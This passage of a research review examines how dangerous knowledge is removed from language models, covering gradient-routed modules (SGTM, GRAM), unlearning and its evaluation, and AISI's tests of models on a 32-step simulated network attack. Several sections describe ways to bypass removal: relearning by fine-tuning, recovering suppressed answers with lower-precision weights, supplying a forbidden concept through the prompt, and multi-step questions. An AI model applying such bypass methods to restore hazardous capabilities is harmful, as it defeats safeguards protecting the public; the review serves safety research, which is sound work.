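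The penalty on biology was 99% with SGTM and 95–96% with the filters. On the adjacent subjects, it was 38% with SGTM, 7% with the weak filter and 67% with the strict one. SGTM also had a 5% penalty on general topics, where the filtered models improved because they used the freed training time for other articles. SGTM thus removed slightly more biology than the weak filter but harmed medicine and chemistry much more. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM still gives the better trade-off, because it retained less biology than either filtered model at any given level of performance on the other subjects.

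In a relearning test, a model that had unlearned biology with RMU recovered it in 50 steps. The model with the weak filter took 325 steps, and both SGTM and the strict filter took 350. Part of SGTM's resistance may come from its slightly poorer general knowledge. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same level of general knowledge, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weak filter. SGTM's loss on biology also fell faster at first, which suggests that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

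The model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%. Training on labelled biology text could change only one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, so the rest of the model never adapted to the subject. In another setup, the researchers reserved more neurons and let this training also change the token embeddings and the output weights of the MLP blocks. The penalty fell to 30% before deletion, but it also fell from 99% to 88% after deletion. Learning biology well seems to require changes to shared parts of the model, and some of the knowledge then stays there after deletion.

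### A shared core with removable modules

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) address this trade-off with a setting that controls how much the shared parts may learn. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave every layer a large core MLP and several small auxiliary ones, one for each dual-use subject. If $E_1$ is the core and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the auxiliary modules, the combined output is

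$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

The switch $m_1$ is always 1, and each other switch is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. All active modules receive the same input and add their results together. The modules share the attention heads and embeddings, which GRAM trains along with the core.

Three settings govern the training:

- Auxiliary spread, $p_{\text{as}}$, is the probability that a batch of dual-use text changes the core as well as its own module. At 0, the core never learns from dual-use text, and at 1 it always does.
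- Core robustness, $p_{\text{cr}}$, is the probability that a randomly chosen module is also active, and learning, during a batch of general text. This teaches the core to work with or without the modules.
- The auxiliary factor, $p_{\text{af}}$, sets how often training draws on each dual-use dataset.

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes the simplest case, in which the core stays frozen during training on dual-use text. In the main test on realistic data, however, $p_{\text{as}}$ was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the dual-use batches.

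Roland and colleagues also convert loss into computing. They train an ordinary model on all the data and fit a curve to its loss on each subject $i$ after $s$ training steps:

$$L_i(s) = A_i\,(s + s_{0,i})^{-\alpha_i}$$

The inverse of this curve, $L_i^{-1}$, gives the number of steps the ordinary model needs to reach a particular loss. If $\ell(M, i)$ is the final loss of model $M$ on subject $i$, its compute ratio is

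$$\text{CR}(M, i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M, i)\big)}{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{ordinary}}, i)\big)}$$

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for every subject switched on and 0 for every subject switched off.

### Testing the modules

The first test used two million children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, which requires a separate model for each configuration, and with MaxEnt and DEMix. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model as uncertain as possible about unwanted text. DEMix gives each subject its own MLPs but has no core MLP that is always active. The table gives the average compute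 ratios.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM closely matched filtering in every column. The effect is also visible in the stories. One prompt describes a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The model has him meet a small glowing alien when the alien module is on, and see tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

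In a second, more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised or proprietary software. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. GRAM needed only one training run, whereas filtering needed five to produce five configurations. Keeping all four modules on hardly affected performance on virology, so a developer could offer different groups of users any of 16 combinations of modules.

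GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. In a 400-million-parameter model, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, though GRAM's general performance was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). This result is consistent with absorption, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results in this setting.

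For the third test, they trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and kept only the virology module on. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed the other subjects more effectively as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by getting better at general language, which the core learns anyway. A larger model learns more that is specific to the subject, so removing that subject has a larger effect.

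The 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on virology. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients at that size, which they didn't offset by sampling the virology data less often. They expect a properly adjusted model to match filtering. They also trained the two largest sizes only once each, so the trend is less certain at those sizes.

In the last two tests, Roland and colleagues tried to restore each removed subject by fine-tuning on 512 passages, or about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, and resistance increased with model size. But the amount of fine-tuning stayed the same while the training data grew about a hundredfold, so the attack on the largest model was much weaker relative to its training data. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as many tokens to attack their filtered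 models. Roland and colleagues expect that more fine-tuning would partly restore a removed subject, even in a filtered model.

### What stays in the core

In the children's stories, deleting a topic's module left a compute ratio of 0.77. A model that had never seen the topic scored 0.78, so the deletion had worked. Stories about aliens share their grammar, characters and plots with other stories, and the core had learned these from the other topics. Roland and colleagues saw the same division in individual sentences about virology and nuclear physics. Deleting a module raised the loss on words such as "viral" and "fission" but had almost no effect on ordinary words. They chose these sentences as illustrations, so the sentences don't show how consistent the pattern is.

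The two figures aren't comparable, although the biology results look far more complete because a 99% penalty corresponds to a ratio of only 0.01. Shilov and colleagues fitted their curves to the final losses of models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues followed the ordinary model through its training. Biology also made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, whereas each subject in the 800-million-parameter test made up only 0.25% of the data, and the general web text probably included some of the same material.

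The modules also rely heavily on the core. DEMix did badly because it had no core, so each of its subject MLPs had to learn basic language from a small dataset. In the same study, Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each dual-use subject. With the virology adapter, the 800-million-parameter model reached a compute ratio of about 0.95 on virology, compared with 0.98 for GRAM. Although the frozen model had never trained on the virology papers, it already contained most of what the adapter needed. However, there were only 40 million tokens of virology, so even the ordinary model had limited specialised knowledge for the adapter to match.

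This is how reusable subroutines should behave. A specialised module can be small because it adds facts and terminology to general abilities in the core, and deleting it leaves those abilities intact. When the core learns more from dual-use text, the model gets better at the subject, but more of the subject survives deletion. When Roland and colleagues raised auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 in their experiment on children's stories, the ratio for topics kept rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the ratio for topics removed rose from 0.69 to 0.89, and to 0.97 after fine-tuning.

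A general skill could end up almost entirely in the core, whatever the settings. In the 800-million-parameter test, the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary program code, and the cybersecurity module from 40 million tokens of research papers. A larger model of this kind would probably learn to trace programs from the ordinary code. Deleting the cybersecurity module would then remove terms and techniques found mainly in the papers but leave much of the ability to find exploitable flaws. The core could also use hazardous information from a prompt, as the filtered models did. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

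### How far the results reach

The tests of SGTM and GRAM measured how well a model predicts text, which may not show whether it can help someone carry out a task. Shilov and colleagues explain that their models were too small for meaningful results even on the WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues used those questions, but multiple-choice questions measure knowledge more than practical skill.

The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have. Nobody knows how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues add that the method would make production training considerably more complicated.

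The evidence also comes from a few overlapping teams. Alex Cloud co-wrote the original gradient routing paper and the studies of SGTM, GRAM and reinforcement learning, so the later studies extend the original work but don't independently replicate it. Roland and colleagues mention a similar method that another group developed at the same time, but that group used it to isolate many individual facts and tested only one model size.

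The most serious limit is entanglement, where removing one capability may necessarily harm related ones. Cloud and colleagues therefore claim only that gradient routing might improve the trade-off between removing a capability and preserving its neighbours. Roland and colleagues and Anthropic both say that some dual-use capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method. The GRAM experiments don't show how separable virology is, because they report average performance across web pages, code and papers, which could stay high while the model got worse at immunology or vaccine design. The Wikipedia experiment did measure neighbouring subjects, and removing biology with SGTM set medicine, chemistry and the environment back by more than a third of their training.

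## Can a model rebuild removed knowledge from what it keeps?

Even if a developer deletes one hazardous fact without damaging anything else, the model may still retain other facts that imply it. The model might recover the deleted fact from these, as someone who forgets a friend's age can work it out from her year of birth.

Even if unlearning removes a fact from the weights entirely, rather than just suppressing it, a model could still derive the fact from the knowledge it keeps. Deeb and Roger's relearning test deliberately excludes this possibility by using facts that don't help in guessing one another.

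### The argument and its premises

Barez and colleagues argue that a model that can no longer reproduce particular content may still reach the same capability by another route. They think unlearning is much better suited to removing identifiable records, such as someone's private data, than to controlling capabilities. They want evaluators to check whether a model can rebuild what it has lost from the knowledge it keeps, and they warn that blocking one route to a dangerous result might lead the model to use another that is harder to detect. They did not run experiments of their own to support these arguments.

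The argument that a model can rebuild removed knowledge needs three premises: the pieces remain in the model, the model can find the right combination among a great many useless ones, and it can carry out that combination reliably. Experiments usually test only one premise at a time, and the evidence for the first is much better than for the other two.

If all three hold, a developer who wants to remove fact C, which follows from A and B, has three options. She can also remove A or B, and lose harmless knowledge. She can weaken the model's ability to draw inferences, which would ruin it for most purposes. Or she can train it to draw every inference except this one. But neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and a general ability with one arbitrary exception is not a simple rule. The exception would probably be shallow enough for a reworded prompt or a little fine-tuning to bypass it,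 though this is an expectation based on how networks learn and has not been proven. The problem mostly doesn't affect facts with few connections to others, because little else implies them. For well-connected facts, it should get worse as models get better at reasoning.

### Putting a concept back through the prompt

A user can also supply the missing knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls this "ununlearning" and illustrates it with an imaginary model that knows six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat has an ear, an eye and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer forbids the topic of tigers and deletes the concept perfectly. All five features of a tiger remain, because the model needs them for cats and zebras. A user can therefore describe a big striped cat, give it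 any name, and ask questions about it. Deleting "striped" would prevent this, but the model would no longer understand zebras.

The tiger is in the same position as a hazardous skill whose every part some harmless skill also uses. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material, the claim is that for a suitable prompt

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

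Better unlearning wouldn't help, since a model that had never seen a tiger would have the same features. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter what users ask and what the model answers. They doubt that filters can be fully reliable, because the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. Users may also learn from a refusal which information is worth looking for.

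The animal examples come from a concept paper with no experiments, and they may make it look too easy to restore removed knowledge through the prompt. Anyone who can define a tiger in one line already knows what a tiger is, but a user who wants a long procedure may lack exactly the piece that was removed. The argument is therefore strongest when the missing piece is short and easy to find elsewhere, and the model can still do the hard reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did this when they used hazardous biology supplied in the prompt.

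### When is a fact deeply unlearned?

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned the first premise into something measurable. They write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows, $R$ a set of logical rules, and $\Omega(K, R)$ everything that follows from $K$ under those rules, including $K$ itself. If unlearning removes the facts $U$, then the target fact $k$ is deeply unlearned when

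$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

Unlearning is superficial if the model has lost the target fact but still knows other facts that together imply it.

Take one of their invented families. The target is the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. One of the rules is

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

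The target follows from the two supporting facts, so the developer must delete one of them. If she deletes the fact that Wyatt's father is Xavier, but the model still knows that Xavier's child is Wyatt, it can work out the father again, so she must delete that too. If Wyatt also has a sister whom the model knows to be Camila's child, it can infer that her brother Wyatt is probably Camila's son. The developer therefore deletes the facts that Wyatt has this sister and that the sister has a brother called Wyatt. Besides the target and its mirror image (Wyatt's mother is Camila), she has now deleted four harmless facts. Grandparents, aunts and uncles would add more facts to delete. In the full dataset, deeply unlearning a single fact can mean removing more than ten facts.

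Developers usually have some choice about which facts to remove to stop a model from deducing a target fact. A deep unlearning set is minimal if restoring any one of its facts would make the target deducible again. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts in the dataset.

The dataset has 100 fictitious people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birth years, and 48 rules. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the facts. They then unlearned 55 family facts, one at a time, with each of four methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. They scored the results as follows, where $U^*$ is whichever minimal set the method came closest to removing:

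$$\text{recall} = \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

Recall is the share of the necessary facts that the method removed, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept.

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy in any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest. When it kept accuracy at 0.8 or more, its recall was 0.75, and when it reached a recall of 0.8, accuracy fell to 0.77. At that recall, the model lost nearly a quarter of everything else it had learned from the dataset in order to forget one fact about one family. Most of the losses were in other family relationships, where accuracy was around 0.6, while accuracy on biographical facts stayed above 0.8. Removing only the target fact was easier, and gradient ascent did it without much loss.

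Even a recall of 0.8 is a lenient standard, because removing all but one of the facts in a minimal set still leaves the deduction possible, unless the method happens to have removed something else that blocks it.

But the experiment also put the methods at a disadvantage, because they trained only on the target fact and had no information about which related facts mattered. Any supporting facts they removed would normally count as collateral damage. Three of the four methods did better on the two larger models, and Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better grasp how facts are related. If that is right, the entanglement that makes ordinary unlearning damage other knowledge helps somewhat here, because removing one fact tends to remove related ones.

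The researchers asked the models for single facts and then applied the rules to the answers, so the models never had to make the deductions themselves. The study is good evidence that the facts needed for the deductions remain after unlearning, but it did not test whether a model would combine them.

### Cutting the supporting facts

A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly, and could infer the removed fact from that. An obvious improvement is to find such supporting facts first and unlearn them too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DUMIC, which it tests on what Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base know about Harry Potter.

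DUMIC starts from the subject of the target fact and prompts the model for other facts about that character. It repeats this for every name in the answer until it has chains of facts that lead to the object of the target fact. It also searches the model's intermediate activity for names that don't appear in its answers, and this increased the number of usable chains by 18% in Qwen and 66% in Gemma. DUMIC then uses a language model to judge whether the facts in each chain imply the target fact, and discards the chains that fail.

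The last step decides what to delete. Let $u(t)$ be the model's confidence in fact $t$. Among all sets $C$ that contain at least one fact from every path, DUMIC chooses

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

This is a minimum cut problem, like finding the least disruptive set of roads to close so that nobody can drive from one town to another. Here, each fact is weighted by the model's confidence in it. Confidence is easy to measure, but a model can have high confidence in trivia and low confidence in facts that people need.

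The researchers chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths and unlearned them together, using five existing methods. They treated a path as only as strong as its weakest fact. If $C_{\text{before}}$ and $C_{\text{after}}$ are the model's confidence in that weakest fact before and after unlearning, the path scores

$$s = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

or 1 if the model gets any fact on the path wrong. An average of 0 means the paths are as strong as before, and 1 means they are all broken. The table shows the results for gradient ascent. Nearby facts are those within three steps of the target that don't support it, and the score is the share on which the model's answer stayed the same. Before unlearning, the reasoning scores were 0.900 for Qwen and 0.814 for Gemma.

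| Model | Facts in the forget set | Paths broken | Nearby facts kept | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
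| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

Deleting every supporting fact severely damaged Gemma. The minimum cut avoided this but left much of the support in place. Across the five unlearning methods, the cut scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on Qwen but only 0.49 to 0.70 on Gemma. General knowledge, measured with MMLU, hardly changed in either model.

Unlearning only the targets did surprisingly well on Qwen, possibly because the 100 best-connected facts about a set of characters often support one another, so deleting all of them already breaks many paths. The cut might help more when the targets are less connected to one another.

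The method also performed worse with more targets. On Qwen, the average score across the five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that their search found a smaller share of the paths for the extra targets. DUMIC can cut only the paths it finds. In Gemma it found 1,376 valid paths, while a search of a reference graph built from the books found 2,794. A hazardous field has far more than 200 facts worth removing, and no complete reference graph to check the search against.

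These scores, too, come from asking the model about supporting facts one at a time. They show that the model has become less confident in the facts. They don't show whether it has lost the facts or merely suppresses them, or how often an unlearned model would have used the paths to work out the answer.

### Leaks through questions with several steps

Researchers can also ask an unlearned model questions that take more than one step. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* with three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and six unlearning methods, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. If the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the question might ask on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. Besides chains like this one, the questions take five other logical forms. For example, a question may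 refer to someone by another name, require the model to eliminate alternatives, or require it to reason backwards from a conclusion that turned out false.

They measured forgetting as the fraction of the original accuracy that was lost:

$$\text{FQ} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

How much a model seemed to have forgotten depended heavily on the form of the question. One method, task vectors, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. It removed 63.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on chains but only 27.6% on backward reasoning. On Qwen3-32B, it removed 76.8% on chains and 31.6% on elimination. With some methods, accuracy on a few forms of question rose after unlearning. A developer who tests only direct questions and simple chains could therefore greatly overestimate how much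 the model has forgotten.

The researchers then tried three known recovery techniques on the questions each model had stopped answering correctly. None of these techniques gives the model new information about the answer. One stores the weights at lower precision, and the other two change how the model is prompted or how its answers are sampled. After gradient ascent, lower precision alone recovered 78–86% of the lost answers to single-step questions and at least 84% of those to multi-step questions. After RMU, it recovered 18–59% of the single-step answers and 19–76% of the multi-step ones, depending on the model. Recovery was higher for multi-step questions in 40 of the 54 combinations of model, unlearning method and recovery technique, though often by only a few points.

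No method removed knowledge thoroughly, prevented its recovery and preserved the model's reasoning. On the Wikidata facts with Llama, a method called PALU removed the most knowledge and resisted recovery well, but the model kept only half of its original score on a reasoning test. With RMU, the model kept 99% of that score, but the method did poorly at preventing recovery.

Qian and colleagues' benchmark is strong evidence that current unlearning is shallow, but weak evidence for their conclusion that the model uses intact related knowledge to reconstruct what it should have lost. The question about Louis Joseph requires the forgotten fact as an intermediate step, but provides no other facts from which to derive it. A model that answers "Europe" probably still has the fact in a form that the direct question doesn't reach, or guesses from the name. The effect of lower precision also points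 to suppression, because rounding can wipe out the small changes that unlearning made to the weights but can't add reasoning ability.

A cleaner test would be to take a model trained without the target fact, make sure it can state the supporting facts, and then prompt it for the target fact.

### Hints scattered through training data

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) comes closer to such a test. It examines whether a model can combine hints from many training documents to infer something that none of them states. If it can, removing every explicit statement of a hazardous fact from the training data might not stop a model from learning it.

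In the best-known of its five tasks, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places with names like "City 50337". Each statement gave the approximate distance or direction between one such place and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. One of the places was Paris, though no document identified it as Paris. After training on about 5,000 statements per place, the model was asked what the places were, with no statements in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. In multiple-choice questions about typical food, where the wrong answers were dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right dish a probability of 57%.

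The other tasks had mixed results. GPT-3.5 could write down most of the simple functions from pairs of their inputs and outputs, including less common ones such as $x + 883$, but it struggled with functions that both multiplied and added. When it had to compose two functions it had learned separately, it beat the baseline by only 6%. In the hardest version, the functions had no names and the training examples came from a mixture of two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but was poor at identifying which functions were in the mixture, though still better than the baseline.

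GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. They caution that the two models may differ in more than size. They also thought the models of the time were unlikely to show this ability where it matters for safety, which would take much more complex inferences. Both models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can't do.

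A more basic reason for caution is that GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to match the new label to a familiar city. To reconstruct a withheld fact about a pathogen, a model would have to infer something it doesn't contain under any name. The fine-tuning data also contained thousands of clean hints about a few hidden places, whereas hints in ordinary training data would be rare and mixed with unrelated text. On the other hand, the ban on written reasoning probably held the models back, because a model that can write out intermediate conclusions doesn't have to make the whole inference at once.

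### From family trees to technical procedures

Two earlier results suggest that rebuilding removed knowledge isn't easy. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had read plenty of ordinary biology but couldn't work out the hazardous facts from it. Lee and colleagues' oracle could add but was slow to learn multiplication, which for whole numbers is only repeated addition. In both cases the model had much of the relevant knowledge but didn't combine it. These were small models answering without extended written reasoning, so a larger one might have managed it.

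Family relationships are also unusually easy to rebuild, because each follows with certainty from a short rule. The same dataset also includes people's jobs, which a model can't deduce from family relationships if unlearning removes them. Technical procedures likewise include some steps that follow from general principles and others that depend on quantities or choices people found by trial and error. Unlearning and filtering should work better on the trial-and-error steps, which are also closer to the rare, specific facts that Sondej and Yang removed most durably. Losing these details may slow a malicious user even if the model can reconstruct the rest.

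The third premise is much harder to satisfy for long procedures. If a procedure has $n$ steps and the model rebuilds each one correctly with probability $p$, it gets the whole procedure right with probability $p^n$, assuming errors are independent and uncorrected. For 20 steps, that is 36% at 95% accuracy per step and 82% at 99%. A deduction with two premises is too short to test this well. Correcting errors can raise these probabilities a lot. A model that writes software can run it, read the error and try again within seconds, while a mistake in a laboratory protocol may take days to show up and may not reveal its cause. Rebuilding is therefore a more realistic worry for cyber skills than for hands-on biology, at least for a model working on its own.

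Procedures are harder to remove than facts. The identity of Camila's child is a single fact, and a developer could in principle list every way to derive it. But a hazardous capability is defined by its result, so any procedure that produces the result is enough. The developer would have to block every such procedure, including those nobody has thought of, because the model could use any that remained.

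## Can harmless skills add up to a hazardous capability?

The methods described so far require a developer to identify hazardous text or a hazardous skill. But a model might become dangerous without learning anything individually hazardous. Writing code, reading manuals, making plans and correcting mistakes are useful in ordinary work. If a model can combine such skills in dangerous ways that its training data never showed, the developer has no hazardous text to filter out and no single skill to unlearn.

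How realistic this worry is depends on how well models combine skills that didn't appear together in training and whether having every necessary skill is enough to complete a long task.

### A theory of new combinations

Understanding a single sentence can require several skills. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations to work out who "they" are. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, represent this as a skill graph, with skills on one side, passages of text on the other, and a line from each passage to every skill it requires. They assume that each passage needs $k$ skills drawn at random from a very large set. They define a model's competence on a skill as its success rate on multiple-choice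 questions about passages that need that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills as its success rate on passages that need both.

The theory takes as given an empirical formula for how a model's loss falls as developers scale it up:

$$L(N, D) = A + \frac{B}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{C}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training data. Even a perfect model would have loss $A$, because a text can often continue in several ways. The rest is excess loss, which Arora and Goyal treat as a measure of misunderstanding. Excess loss falls by about half when $N$ and $D$ both grow tenfold.

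If a small model makes serious mistakes on at most 10% of passages, a model scaled up tenfold makes them on at most 5%. When the passages are joined in random pairs, at most 10% of the joined passages contain one of the larger model's mistakes, and each joined passage requires twice as many skills. The calculation that guarantees the small model a level of competence on single skills therefore guarantees the larger model the same level on pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four skills.

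With tens of thousands of skills, there are far more sets of four skills than a training corpus could contain. A model that is competent on even 10% of these sets must therefore be competent on many that did not appear in its training data.

The guarantee may not cover hazardous combinations of skills. It applies to most sets of skills, but not all. For example, it might guarantee that the model succeeds on at least 84% of the relevant passages for at least 80% of skill sets, with no guarantee for the rest. It also depends on drawing skills at random, while a hazardous task may need skills that people rarely write about together. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that their measure of competence doesn't cover texts with a different mix of skills from the original distribution.

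They also leave "combining" undefined. In their proof, two skills count as used together even if they belong to different halves of a joined passage and the halves are unrelated. Real procedures often require a harder kind of combination, in which the result of one step determines what the next step should be.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) presents a competing theory with stricter conditions for combining skills. In this theory, a model can combine two skills only if its training texts link them often enough, through enough different pairs of concepts, and only after it has learned the simpler skills that both require. More advanced skills need more links. If this is right, a developer could make a hazardous combination less likely by filtering out texts that link the skills, though the model would keep each skill. Both theories depend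 on assumptions about how text and skills relate, so answering the question requires experiments.

### Testing random combinations

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether models can combine skills. Arora and Goyal both worked on this study, so it isn't an independent check of their theory. The researchers listed 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing. For each prompt, they picked $k$ skills and a topic at random and asked a model to write about the topic in at most $k - 1$ sentences, using all the skills. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer a prompt with four skills.

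GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers spot-checked the grades. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the best of three answers earned full marks. In the stricter version, the researchers left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
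| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

Larger models in the LLaMA-2 family did better than smaller ones, as the theory predicts, but every model got worse as the number of skills grew. With six skills, GPT-4 used 84% of the skills correctly on average but earned full marks on only 29% of prompts. Occasional failures on single skills add up when an answer needs every skill.

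Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of GPT-4's combinations were new. In a large public corpus, the average skill in the stricter version appeared with a frequency of at most 0.0144, and the average topic with a frequency of at most 0.0022. If skills occur independently, a corpus of 50 billion sentences should contain a given topic with a given set of $k$ skills at most

$$0.0144^k \times 0.0022 \times (5 \times 10^{10})$$

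times on average. This is about 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the five-skill prompts, so even if the corpus covered 7% of the possible combinations, more than a third of its successes were new. With six skills, nearly all of them were.

The estimate assumes that the skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. If skills tend to occur together, the combinations would be more common than estimated. GPT-4's training data is also secret, so the public corpus is only a proxy for it. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that a 2023 model could already produce combinations it hadn't seen. It's weaker evidence about hazardous tasks, because a metaphor and a logical argument can appear in the same text without either depending on the other.

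### Too many combinations to test

If models can use new combinations, a developer might want to test them all before release. The number of ways to choose $k$ skills from 100 is

$$\binom{100}{2} = 4{,}950, \qquad \binom{100}{3} = 161{,}700, \qquad \binom{100}{4} = 3{,}921{,}225$$

One hundred skills is a very low estimate for a language model. With 1,000 skills, there are about 41 billion sets of four. If the order of the skills also matters, each set gives 24 sequences to test.

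Skill-Mix uses random sampling to estimate how well a model combines skills on average, but random sampling is a poor way to find rare hazardous combinations. If 10 of the 3.9 million sets of four skills were hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 sets would have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of them.

Developers can avoid this search by starting from a hazardous result, such as a successful attack on a network, and testing whether the model can achieve it by any route, without listing the skills involved. These tests also show whether a model that has the necessary skills can combine them, but they only cover results that somebody has thought of.

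### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and that no model before Claude Mythos Preview had finished the attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

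Models that succeeded on single tasks didn't necessarily succeed at the whole attack. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest single tasks on every attempt, although AISI estimates that each would take an expert more than eight hours. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that on easier single tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6 and other leading models. The models differed much more clearly when they had to complete a long series of steps.

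AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of an attack and then stalled. On single tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like models released four months earlier, but on the full attack it was nearly seven months behind. The single tasks may not cover every skill the attack needs, so AISI can't tell from these results whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular skill or the ability to plan and act over a long task.

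### Reliability and retries

With independent errors and no corrections, as in the earlier calculation for long procedures, the chances of completing all 32 steps at 90% and 98% reliability per step are

$$0.90^{32} \approx 0.03, \qquad 0.98^{32} \approx 0.52$$

On the same assumptions, finishing 3 of 10 attempts requires a reliability of about 96.3% per step, and finishing 6 of 10 requires about 98.4%. This improvement of about two percentage points would double the completion rate, but a test of single steps could easily miss it.

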